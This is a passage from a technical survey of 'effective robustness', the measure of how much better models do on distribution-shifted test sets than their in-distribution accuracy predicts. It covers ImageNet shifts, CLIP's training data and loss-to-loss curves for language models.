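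Individual models show the problem more clearly.

| Model | ρ on corruptions | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 14.2 | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on four of the corruptions | 13.3 | 0.1 |

These methods improve accuracy on corrupted images, as intended, and the large gains don't come from higher ID accuracy. But the gains don't carry over to new photographs from Flickr. The same two DeepAugment models did have effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R. Among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, the correlation between corruption robustness and ImageNet-R robustness was 0.76. A synthetic test can therefore be informative about a particular natural shift, but a developer would need evidence for that shift before relying on the test.

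Failing to control for ID accuracy can make the connection look much stronger. Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under changes of color, brightness and saturation. More accurate models do better on both, which would produce a high correlation even if neither kind of robustness affected the other. Using effective robustness, Taori's team found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. They also used more carefully checked video data, which may explain part of the difference.

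In a more direct test, they trained a model on images with altered saturation, which reduced its accuracy loss under such changes from 12 points to 1. On video its accuracy still fell 18 points, compared with 19 for a model without this training. Some other corruptions, such as changes in brightness, correlated better with natural dataset shifts, but training on them didn't produce substantial effective robustness on those shifts either.

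### What the measure depends on

Effective robustness is a distance from a fitted line, so it depends on which models the line is fitted to. Taori and colleagues excluded any model with extra data or a robustness method from the fit, so their $\rho$ compares a model with ordinary ImageNet training as of 2020. Shi and colleagues instead fitted one line to 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the ID test set and CIFAR-10.2 as the OOD test set, the models trained only on CIFAR-10 had an average $\rho$ of −1.65 points. A line fitted to those models alone would have put their average near zero. The choice of ID test set raises a similar problem for models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned web images instead of ImageNet.

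Researchers can also report effective robustness for each shift separately or combine several shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a common variant that averages a model's accuracy over several ImageNet shifts before computing $\rho$. This gives a single score, but that score could be high because of a large gain on artwork even if the model gains nothing on ordinary photographs.

#### Axes and extrapolation

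The choice of transform matters little in the middle of the range and more near the top. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fitted a logit line for ImageNetV2 with a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896. The table applies that line and the two lines from the first section to the model with 80% and 72% accuracy and to NoisyStudent, whose ImageNetV2 accuracy was about 80.8%.

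| Line | Prediction at 80% | ρ of the 72% model | Prediction at 88.3% | ρ of NoisyStudent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages, Recht and colleagues | 68.6% | 3.4 | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Probit, Baek and colleagues | 68.7% | 3.3 | 79.3% | 1.5 |
| Logit, Andreassen and colleagues | 68.8% | 3.2 | 79.8% | 1.0 |

NoisyStudent's effective robustness is three times as large with raw percentages as with logits. The first and last lines are fitted to nearly the same models, so most of that difference comes from the axes. Andreassen and colleagues report fits with an R² of 0.984 for raw percentages, 0.995 for probits and 0.996 for logits. This is a reason to reject the raw scale, but hardly a reason to prefer logits to probits. Those two scales still give estimates half a point apart for a gain of about one point.

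The predictions diverge partly because NoisyStudent is more accurate on ImageNet than any standard model in Taori's testbed. The best standard model has 84.7% accuracy, so the baseline at NoisyStudent's 88.3% is an extrapolation. People want to evaluate new models that are more accurate than all standard ones, but $\beta$ is least certain for these models.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a trend that changed at high accuracy. It compared models' scores on the original ImageNet labels with their scores on ReaL, a more complete set of labels for the same images. The slope was 0.86 for the less accurate half of the models and 0.51 for the more accurate half. Extending the line fitted to the less accurate half would have made the more accurate models look unusually poor. Only the labels changed here, not the images, but the slope could also change under a distribution shift, and a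 high R² among less accurate models wouldn't rule that out.

#### Whether the shifted images are equally hard

Reaching the diagonal is a sensible goal only if an ideal classifier could do equally well on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore chose natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed, and they cite an experiment in which humans were similarly accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

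Later work found another difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Many photographs show several objects from the list of classes, but the usual score accepts only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models with a score that considers as many of the model's top guesses as the image has valid labels, so an image with three valid labels is scored on the top three guesses. This made the accuracy gap between the two datasets substantially smaller, and they conclude that much of the reported drop is an artifact of the scoring.

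They attribute this mainly to a higher share of images with several valid labels in ImageNetV2. In an earlier hand-labeled sample of 1,000 images from each set, which they cite, the shares were 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet. That difference could account for at most 4.4 points of a drop of 11 or more. The rest would have to come from something else, such as how often the model's first guess is the one accepted label.

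Extra difficulty of this kind doesn't necessarily distort effective robustness. If the OOD images are harder for every model, the whole line moves down and $\rho$ stays about the same, because $\rho$ measures distance from the line, not from the diagonal. However, part of the gap below the diagonal may be impossible to close, which would limit how much models can improve.

The distortion is more serious when labeling problems affect some models more than others. Anzaku and colleagues found that when an image has several correct labels, models differ considerably in how well they rank them, so a $\rho$ of one point on ImageNetV2 could partly reflect which valid object a model tends to name first. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that selecting images because classifiers fail on them, as was done for ImageNet-A, also raises the share of wrong labels, and a model is then marked wrong for giving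 the right answer.

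## Experiments with pretrained and fine-tuned models

Extra training data was the main source of effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found in 2020, but its effect was small and inconsistent. Developers pretrain many models with extra data on a large general dataset, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for the task. They can also use a pretrained model without fine-tuning, which is known as zero-shot prediction.

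Pretraining makes the term "in-distribution" (ID) harder to apply. A model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has learned from both datasets. Miller and colleagues still count only CIFAR-10 as ID, because it is the training set for the task. A zero-shot model has no such training set, so its ID test data are undefined under this convention.

### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models in the 2021 survey

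Miller and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on the ID data with models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ID data. The pretrained models had higher ID and OOD accuracy on all three datasets in the comparison. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, they were farther up the same line as the models trained from scratch, so pretraining had the same effect as other ways of raising ID accuracy. On iWildCam, they followed a different line, which also seemed to depend on the weight decay used in fine-tuning.

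The team conjectures that this difference comes from camera viewpoint. The iWildCam training photographs may cover a limited range of viewpoints, while ImageNet's are more varied. A model pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have learned to recognize an animal from many angles, which would help with photographs from new cameras. This ability would help less with FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. The team didn't test this conjecture, and they name lighting, pose and background as other possible explanations.

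Zero-shot models did not fall on the CIFAR-10.2 line. ImageNet has classes that match all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the team could test ImageNet models on resized CIFAR-10 images and consider only their predictions for the matching classes. These models formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it.

A common explanation for the usual drop in accuracy is that training on ID data biases a model toward patterns that work better on the ID test set than elsewhere. ImageNet models were trained on neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR-10.2, so their training should not favor either test set. Their accuracy drops less, which suggests that this bias accounts for part of the usual drop. It still drops somewhat, which suggests that the new images are also harder for current methods, although humans do about equally well on both sets. Both test sets are OOD for these models, so their line relates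 two OOD accuracies.

Accuracy on the line also tested approaches between zero-shot prediction and full fine-tuning, such as a linear probe, which trains only a new final layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. These models generally stayed closer to the original line than zero-shot models.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Zero-shot models are off the line, but fine-tuned models are often on it. Andreassen and colleagues tracked this change by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, and on ImageNet after pretraining on Google's JFT dataset.

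The effective robustness of pretrained models peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded. Models with the same architectures but no pretraining never had much effective robustness. The pattern was the same for different learning rates and loss functions, and for fine-tuning either the whole network or only its last layer.

As the pretrained models' effective robustness fell, their OOD accuracy kept rising, but by less than expected from the rise in their ID accuracy. Stopping fine-tuning at the peak in effective robustness would therefore give a model that is unusually robust for its ID accuracy but less accurate on the shifted images than it could have been with further fine-tuning.

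Whether fine-tuning removed a model's effective robustness depended on the distribution shift. After fine-tuning, one large model pretrained on JFT was on the linear trend for ImageNetV2 but kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

#### What makes the peak higher

Peaks were higher for larger networks and for models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. When the team pretrained on random fractions of JFT, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose with the amount of data and then leveled off, possibly because they had fixed the number of training steps. Taori and colleagues had found no such effect for random subsets of ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that the amount of data matters only when the data come from a different distribution than the task's training set.

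Models fine-tuned on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images had higher effective robustness but lower accuracy than models fine-tuned on 5,000 random ones.

Models near their peak also made different mistakes from standard models. All the standard ImageNet models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. A JFT model at its peak got 10% of these right, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would get about 0.1%. The 237 images it got right came from 198 classes, and the team found no pattern in them. So these models aren't just slightly more accurate versions of standard models. But unusual predictions don't guarantee effective robustness, because one fine-tuned model with almost no effective robustness also got different images right than the standard models did.

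#### Attempts to keep it

One hypothesis was that models lose effective robustness because they forget what they learned in pretraining. An experiment tested this by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By the time the model reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not increase effective robustness. Keeping the original ImageNet classes as the model's outputs didn't help either, nor did changing the difficulty of the examples during training.

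*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared seven fine-tuning methods and found that OOD robustness was lowest with linear probing (61%) and highest with full fine-tuning (73%), although full fine-tuning changes the pretrained network far more. But these scores don't measure effective robustness, so full fine-tuning could raise them while moving models back toward the line.

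### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made pretraining much more important to this debate. It was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. It has an image network and a text network, which output vectors of the same length. A contrastive loss trains them to produce similar vectors for an image and its own text, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched images and texts.

This makes zero-shot classification possible for almost any list of classes. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and CLIP chooses the class whose text is most similar to the image. In the notation of *Interpreting CLIP*, where $f_v$ is the image network, $f_t$ is the text network and $x_t^{(k)}$ is the text for class $k$, the predicted class for an image $x$ is

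$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\left[f_v(x),\, f_t\left(x_t^{(k)}\right)\right].$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts. The best one was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-101 trained on that dataset. CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. NoisyStudent's drop on ImageNetV2 was only about an eighth smaller than the baseline predicted.

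Most of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. This is worse than the fading advantage that Andreassen and colleagues saw, because the adapted model's accuracy itself fell on some shifts.

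*Interpreting CLIP* found a smaller loss of effective robustness with newer CLIP models. It tested 16 image networks with various architectures and pretraining datasets. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness, but almost all of them kept a substantial amount. However, the paper averaged effective robustness over five shifts, which could hide a loss on ImageNetV2.

It also found that in many of the robust models, a few numbers in the image vector were far larger than the rest. These outliers disappeared after fine-tuning, and none of the models without effective robustness had them. A developer who doesn't know a model's training data could use them as a hint of robustness, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause it.

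### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five that might explain its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the contrastive loss.

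"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" introduces ImageNet-Captions to isolate the effect of text in training. The dataset pairs 463,622 labeled ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. The paper compares a CLIP-style model trained on the captions with an ordinary classifier trained on the labels. On most natural shifts, both followed roughly the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but added no effective robustness.

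The best model trained on the original captions had only 31.5% ImageNet accuracy, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so this test leaves some doubt about more accurate models. CLIP-style training on all of ImageNet, with captions that simply named the class, reduces that doubt because it gave 76.6% accuracy and about the same robustness as an ordinary classifier. But those captions contain no more information than a label, so this result tests the training method more than natural language.

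In their second main experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the text but kept the varied images. They used YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images that gives CLIP effective robustness when it is trained on them. They took a network pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. They processed the text only by searching it for class names.

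| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models also had similar effective robustness. Together with the first experiment, this is good evidence that the images affect effective robustness more than the captions do. Models had similar robustness with and without captions when the images were the same, but changing the images changed their robustness.

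The remaining candidates had little effect. More than a hundred variations of the test-time text, some with random words added, increased effective robustness only when they reduced accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses does. Contrastive losses applied to ImageNet images without text gave little or no effective robustness. The evidence on the number of images comes from the earlier random-subset experiments, which don't rule out that a larger web dataset helps by including more unusual images.

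The conclusion that the training distribution is the main cause has held up fairly well, but the role of text may not be settled. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Xue and colleagues from the same year in which rich captions seemed to contribute to robustness.

### The objection about the ID test set

All these results use ImageNet as the ID test set, even for models that never trained on it. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 how much this choice matters. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. To get a second ID test set, they held out 22,550 YFCC images and labeled them automatically by matching their tags to ImageNet classes.

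The line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models at nearly all accuracies when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below it when the axis showed YFCC accuracy. Each group looked more robust when the ID test came from the other group's training data, because models tend to do worse on such a test, which lowers the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts for them.

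Their solution is to control for both accuracies. In place of a line they fit a plane,

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x \, \text{logit}(x) + w_y \, \text{logit}(y) + b\right),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from the fit. This prediction replaces $\beta(x)$ in the definition of effective robustness.

The ID test set is CIFAR-10 for the first two rows of the table below and ImageNet for the rest. The four ImageNet shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. LAION is a collection of captioned web images, and OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP.

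| Models | OOD data | Effective robustness, one ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| CLIP trained on YFCC | Four ImageNet shifts | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | Four ImageNet shifts | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP trained on LAION (not used in the fit) | Four ImageNet shifts | 22.59 | 1.30 |

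The first row revisits the zero-shot result of Miller and colleagues. ImageNet models were 3.91 points above the line for CIFAR-10.2 when the prediction used only CIFAR-10 accuracy. When the prediction also used their ImageNet accuracy, nearly all of this advantage disappeared.

#### Does this explain the gain away?

Part of the improvement is automatic, because adding a second predictor to a least-squares fit can't make it worse on the models used to fit it. The second predictor can also absorb a difference between two groups of models if it separates them, as YFCC accuracy does. Models left out of the fit are therefore a better test. For OpenCLIP, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6, which strongly supports the plane. But for LAION-trained CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, it fell only from 3.6 to 3.3, and on ImageNet-Sketch it rose from 4.8 to 7.5.

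The plane also left some gains unexplained. OpenCLIP still had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, gave CLIP models pretrained on LAION an average of 4.7 points across the four shifts, compared with 2.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. With ImageNet as the only ID test set, the values were 8.3 and −1.3. Averaging weights may therefore preserve effective robustness better than the methods Andreassen and colleagues had tried. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because an averaged model's training distribution is unclear.

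The result is also compatible with varied training data causing the gain. Accuracy on a YFCC test set partly measures what a model has learned from YFCC-like images. If training on those images improves OOD accuracy, as Fang and colleagues argue, then comparing models at equal YFCC accuracy removes much of the effect they were measuring. The objection therefore changes what counts as ID more than it explains the gain. A model trained on YFCC will usually still do better on ImageNetV2 than a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that was not.

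The objection is much stronger against the claim that CLIP's training method makes a model generalize better, because that claim shouldn't reverse when one reasonable ID test set is swapped for another. The single line is still informative for choosing a model to use on ImageNet-like photographs, but the plane is a fairer way to judge a training method across different datasets. Using the plane requires knowing what every model trained on, and OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so nobody can construct a matching ID test set for the original model.

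### What counts as OOD for a model trained on the web

It is also unclear which test sets count as OOD for these models. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were clearly OOD for a model trained almost entirely on photographs, but a web dataset may contain millions of sketches and paintings.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images very similar to the test sets from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well. But removing near-copies of a test sketch leaves other sketches in place. In their 2024 study, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in that filtered dataset were renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

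They therefore tried to remove the whole category. After labeling thousands of images by hand, they trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions and ran them on about 200 million LAION images. They kept only images that the classifiers identified with high confidence, leaving 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size.

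| Training data, 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing under a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of renditions better than comparing with random LAION images, because the random set also contains many images that the classifiers couldn't label confidently. Relative to models trained on random LAION images, CLIP models trained only on photographs did about as badly on renditions with 57 million training images as with 4 million, so adding more photographs alone is unlikely to close the gap, at least within that range.

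On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which mostly contain photographs, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as a model trained on ordinary LAION data. It had far less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP models' large gains on artwork thus come mostly from the artwork in their training data.

The gain on photographs is harder to interpret. Training on web photographs may teach models features that carry over to new conditions, or the photographs may simply include the unusual angles and settings that make a test set like ObjectNet hard for ImageNet models. Removing images by style can't distinguish these explanations, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other kinds of shift to be harder to define well enough for a classifier.

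One way around this is to test on images that web data rarely contain, as the OOD benchmark *LAION-C* (2025) does for web-scale vision models. MNIST's handwritten digits were an early example. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on them was 88%, lower than that of a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, and OpenAI found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

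## Evidence from language models

Researchers usually know an image classifier's training set and can say which test images are ID, but this is harder for language models. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, and developers often don't disclose what the collection contains. The models in the SQuAD reproduction shared a training set for the task, but many current models answer benchmark questions without being trained on a dataset for that task. Benchmark questions may also have leaked into the training text, so a model may have seen them before.

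Researchers can avoid this problem by training new models on public text. These studies mostly compare losses instead of accuracies. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. For a multiple-choice question, researchers measure the loss on the text of the correct answer, with the question as context. This loss often improves smoothly while a small model's accuracy is still no better than guessing. Accuracy is also noisier because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

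### A curve that relates two losses

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) to computer code (StarCoder). The team found that a model's loss $L_0$ on its own kind of training text predicts its loss $L_1$ on another text or task through a shifted power law:

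$$L_1(f) \approx K \cdot \left(L_0(f) - E_0\right)^{\kappa} + E_{1|0}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the lowest loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could reach on the training distribution, and $E_{1|0}$ is that model's loss on the second distribution. The team estimated both by fitting loss as a function of model size and amount of data, then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$ to the pairs of losses.

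Moving $E_{1|0}$ to the left and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\left(L_1 - E_{1|0}\right) \approx \kappa \, \ln\left(L_0 - E_0\right) + \ln K,$$

which is a straight line with slope $\kappa$ and intercept $\ln K$. The logarithms do for losses what the probit transform does for accuracies. But the probit transform is the same for every dataset, while $E_0$ and $E_{1|0}$ need estimating each time. Brandfonbrener's team suspects that poor estimates of them explain many of the cases where the curve fits badly.

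HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the fitted constants are $K = 0.93$, $\kappa = 1.08$, $E_0 = 1.97$ and $E_{1|0} = 2.12$. A model with a FineWeb-Edu loss of 3.00 is 1.03 above the minimum, $E_0$, so its predicted HellaSwag loss is $0.93 \times 1.03^{1.08} + 2.12 = 3.08$. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, $K = 4.68$, $\kappa = 0.36$ and $E_{1|0} = 0.07$. The table lists both curves' predictions at four FineWeb-Edu losses.

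| FineWeb-Edu loss | Predicted HellaSwag loss | Predicted ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.75 | 2.83 | 4.35 |
| 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.79 |
| 2.25 | 2.36 | 3.03 |

Successive reductions of 0.25 in FineWeb-Edu loss lower HellaSwag loss by similar amounts. On ARC-Easy, the reductions in loss grow from 0.45 to 0.76 because $\kappa$ is below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that tasks like ARC-Easy resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn. The curve bends the other way when models trained on text with little or no code are tested on StarCoder, so further improvement on English eventually reduces code loss only slightly.

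The curves also show that adding data of the same kind can reduce loss on the second dataset only down to a limit, which can be well above the loss of a model trained directly on that dataset. A probit line with a positive slope has no such limit, since predicted OOD accuracy approaches 100% as ID accuracy does.

The fits remained fairly accurate for six models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. In a harder test, the team predicted a large model's loss after training on a new dataset, using only earlier results from FineWeb-Edu and eight small models trained on the new dataset. Predictions from FineWeb-Edu training loss had an average error of 1.6% for HellaSwag but 10.2% for ARC-Easy.

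### Which training choices move the curve

These experiments used one architecture and one training recipe, so they couldn't show which choices the curve depends on. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such choices with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained models with up to 420 million parameters, using two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, the standard design, which has direct access to every earlier token in its context. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory.

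The training text was FineWeb-Edu, C4 (filtered web pages) or The Pile UC, which is a mixed collection called The Pile with copyrighted material removed. The team added published models with up to 20 billion parameters. It measured every model's loss on held-out text from five datasets and on nine benchmarks, then fitted curves to between 200 and 800 checkpoints per configuration.

The team then changed one factor at a time and trained again, much as Miller and colleagues had done with image classifiers. If a factor has no effect on the relation between the losses, the new checkpoints fall on the old curve. For the published models, the team lacked some combinations of data, tokenizer and architecture, so it compared models that differed in one of these and matched on the other two. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can produce different numbers of tokens from the same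 text, so the team measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token.

| Factor changed | Options in the team's own training runs | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile UC | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 million to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |
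| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |

The area spans 2 bits per byte on the horizontal axis, so the average gap between curves is 0.11 bits per byte for a change of data and about 0.01 for the other changes. The optimizer result covers only different settings of AdamW, because runs with the closely related Adam optimizer generally failed to converge and the team left them out.

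Comparing individual models directly makes the size of the effects easier to see. These models have about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. Losses are per token.

| Training data | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same dataset | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
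| The Pile UC | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile UC | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

Changing the data moves the loss on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, by more than 2 points, while changing the architecture moves it by at most 0.29. C4 gives the lowest loss on HellaSwag but the highest on MMLU, so no dataset has the lowest loss on both tests.

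Architecture still makes some difference on individual tasks. With FineWeb-Edu, Llama and Mamba models with equal losses on held-out text differ by 0.46 in their ARC-Easy losses. A slightly smaller pair differs by 0.36 in the same direction. The claim that architecture matters little therefore holds better for averages over tasks than for individual tasks.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that one group of published models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell off the expected curve. These models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict tokens (weight tying), which the team's own models don't do. Weight tying could explain the difference, but the team didn't test it. They also cite 2024 work by Saunshi and colleagues in which growing a model's depth during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy. So the evidence covers common ways of training a language model,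 and an unusual method could still move the curve.

### How far the parallel with vision goes

The main result resembles what Taori, Fang and their colleagues found for image models, where varied training data moved models off the line and most other changes did not. Adding text from the same dataset moves a language model along its curve, just as adding ImageNet images moves a classifier along its line.

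ImageNetV2 has the same task as ImageNet with slightly different photographs, but the language experiments compare loss on web pages with loss on science questions, which are not a shifted version of the same data. The relation between the two losses may partly reflect how much text about science the training data contain.

A smooth loss curve also doesn't guarantee a useful relation between accuracies. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though its loss there followed the power law. Brandfonbrener's team had similar trouble predicting accuracy directly from training loss, because a power law can't fit a range of weak models that all perform at chance. The team did find that loss on a benchmark's correct answers had a fairly consistent relation to its error rate, whatever the training data.

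The choice of horizontal axis raises the same problem that Shi and colleagues found for CLIP. To compare training datasets, Mayilvahanan's team plotted every model's loss on FineWeb-Edu, which is ID text for only one of the groups. Some of the distance between the curves must come from that choice. The distance was still large with C4 on the axis, but C4 isn't neutral either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that changing the validation text can reverse which training dataset appears better. The MMLU losses in the table above are more convincing evidence that training data has an effect, because the models are the same size and had the same amount of training, and the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

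#### Tests of the curve in 2026

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that, on every benchmark, all its models fell on a single curve relating their score to their validation loss. The models covered a modest range of sizes, from 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some were trained by repeating the same text and others with paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing changes the training text, so apparently some changes to the data don't move a model to a new curve.

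The role of optimizer settings is less settled. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay during pretraining, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Lower pretraining loss usually went with higher accuracy after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss ended up less accurate. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result from Mayilvahanan's team, who tested models without fine-tuning. It does mean that models with similar pretraining loss can respond differently to further training.

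*Nexus* (2026) claims a stronger exception, in which an optimizer reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as standard ones but gives better results on downstream tasks, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The result is hard for others to check because the training data are proprietary. If it holds up, it would show that the choice of optimizer can move a model off the curve even when the data stay the same.

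Small differences in loss are weak evidence. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), the validation losses of two Mamba models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017. One model scored higher on four of seven benchmarks and the other on three, and their average accuracies differed by 0.3 points. Models this small score close to chance on several of these tasks, so the comparison couldn't have detected a small benefit.

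### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a language model a definite training set for a task, so ID and OOD accuracy have their usual meanings. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo2 models, with 2.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was trained on 128 examples from one dataset, either MNLI or SNLI, and then evaluated on seven OOD tests. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each test.

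The pattern depends considerably on the test, as the results for the largest model in each family show. These results are averages over three runs after training on MNLI.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | SNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 89.0% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 87.4% | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.9% |

OPT and OLMo2 have similar in-distribution (ID) accuracy on MNLI. But OPT is 21 points more accurate on SciTail, which uses science questions, while OLMo2 is 18 points more accurate on PAWS, which uses sentence pairs with many words in common. Across the seven models' average accuracies, the squared correlation with MNLI accuracy is 0.94 for SNLI, 0.30 for SciTail and 0.02 for PAWS. Seven models are too few to establish a linear relationship, and OLMo2's MNLI accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. Still,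 the differences between OPT and OLMo2 are too large to dismiss, and one ID score would be a poor guide to choosing between them for a new kind of text.

The study's main analysis compared checkpoints within each fine-tuning run to test whether those that did unusually well on one OOD test, after controlling for ID accuracy, also did so on another. The correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. Larger models showed no clearer pattern. High effective robustness on one language test is therefore little reason to expect it on another. The study couldn't establish whether the models had seen any of the tests in pretraining.

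### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

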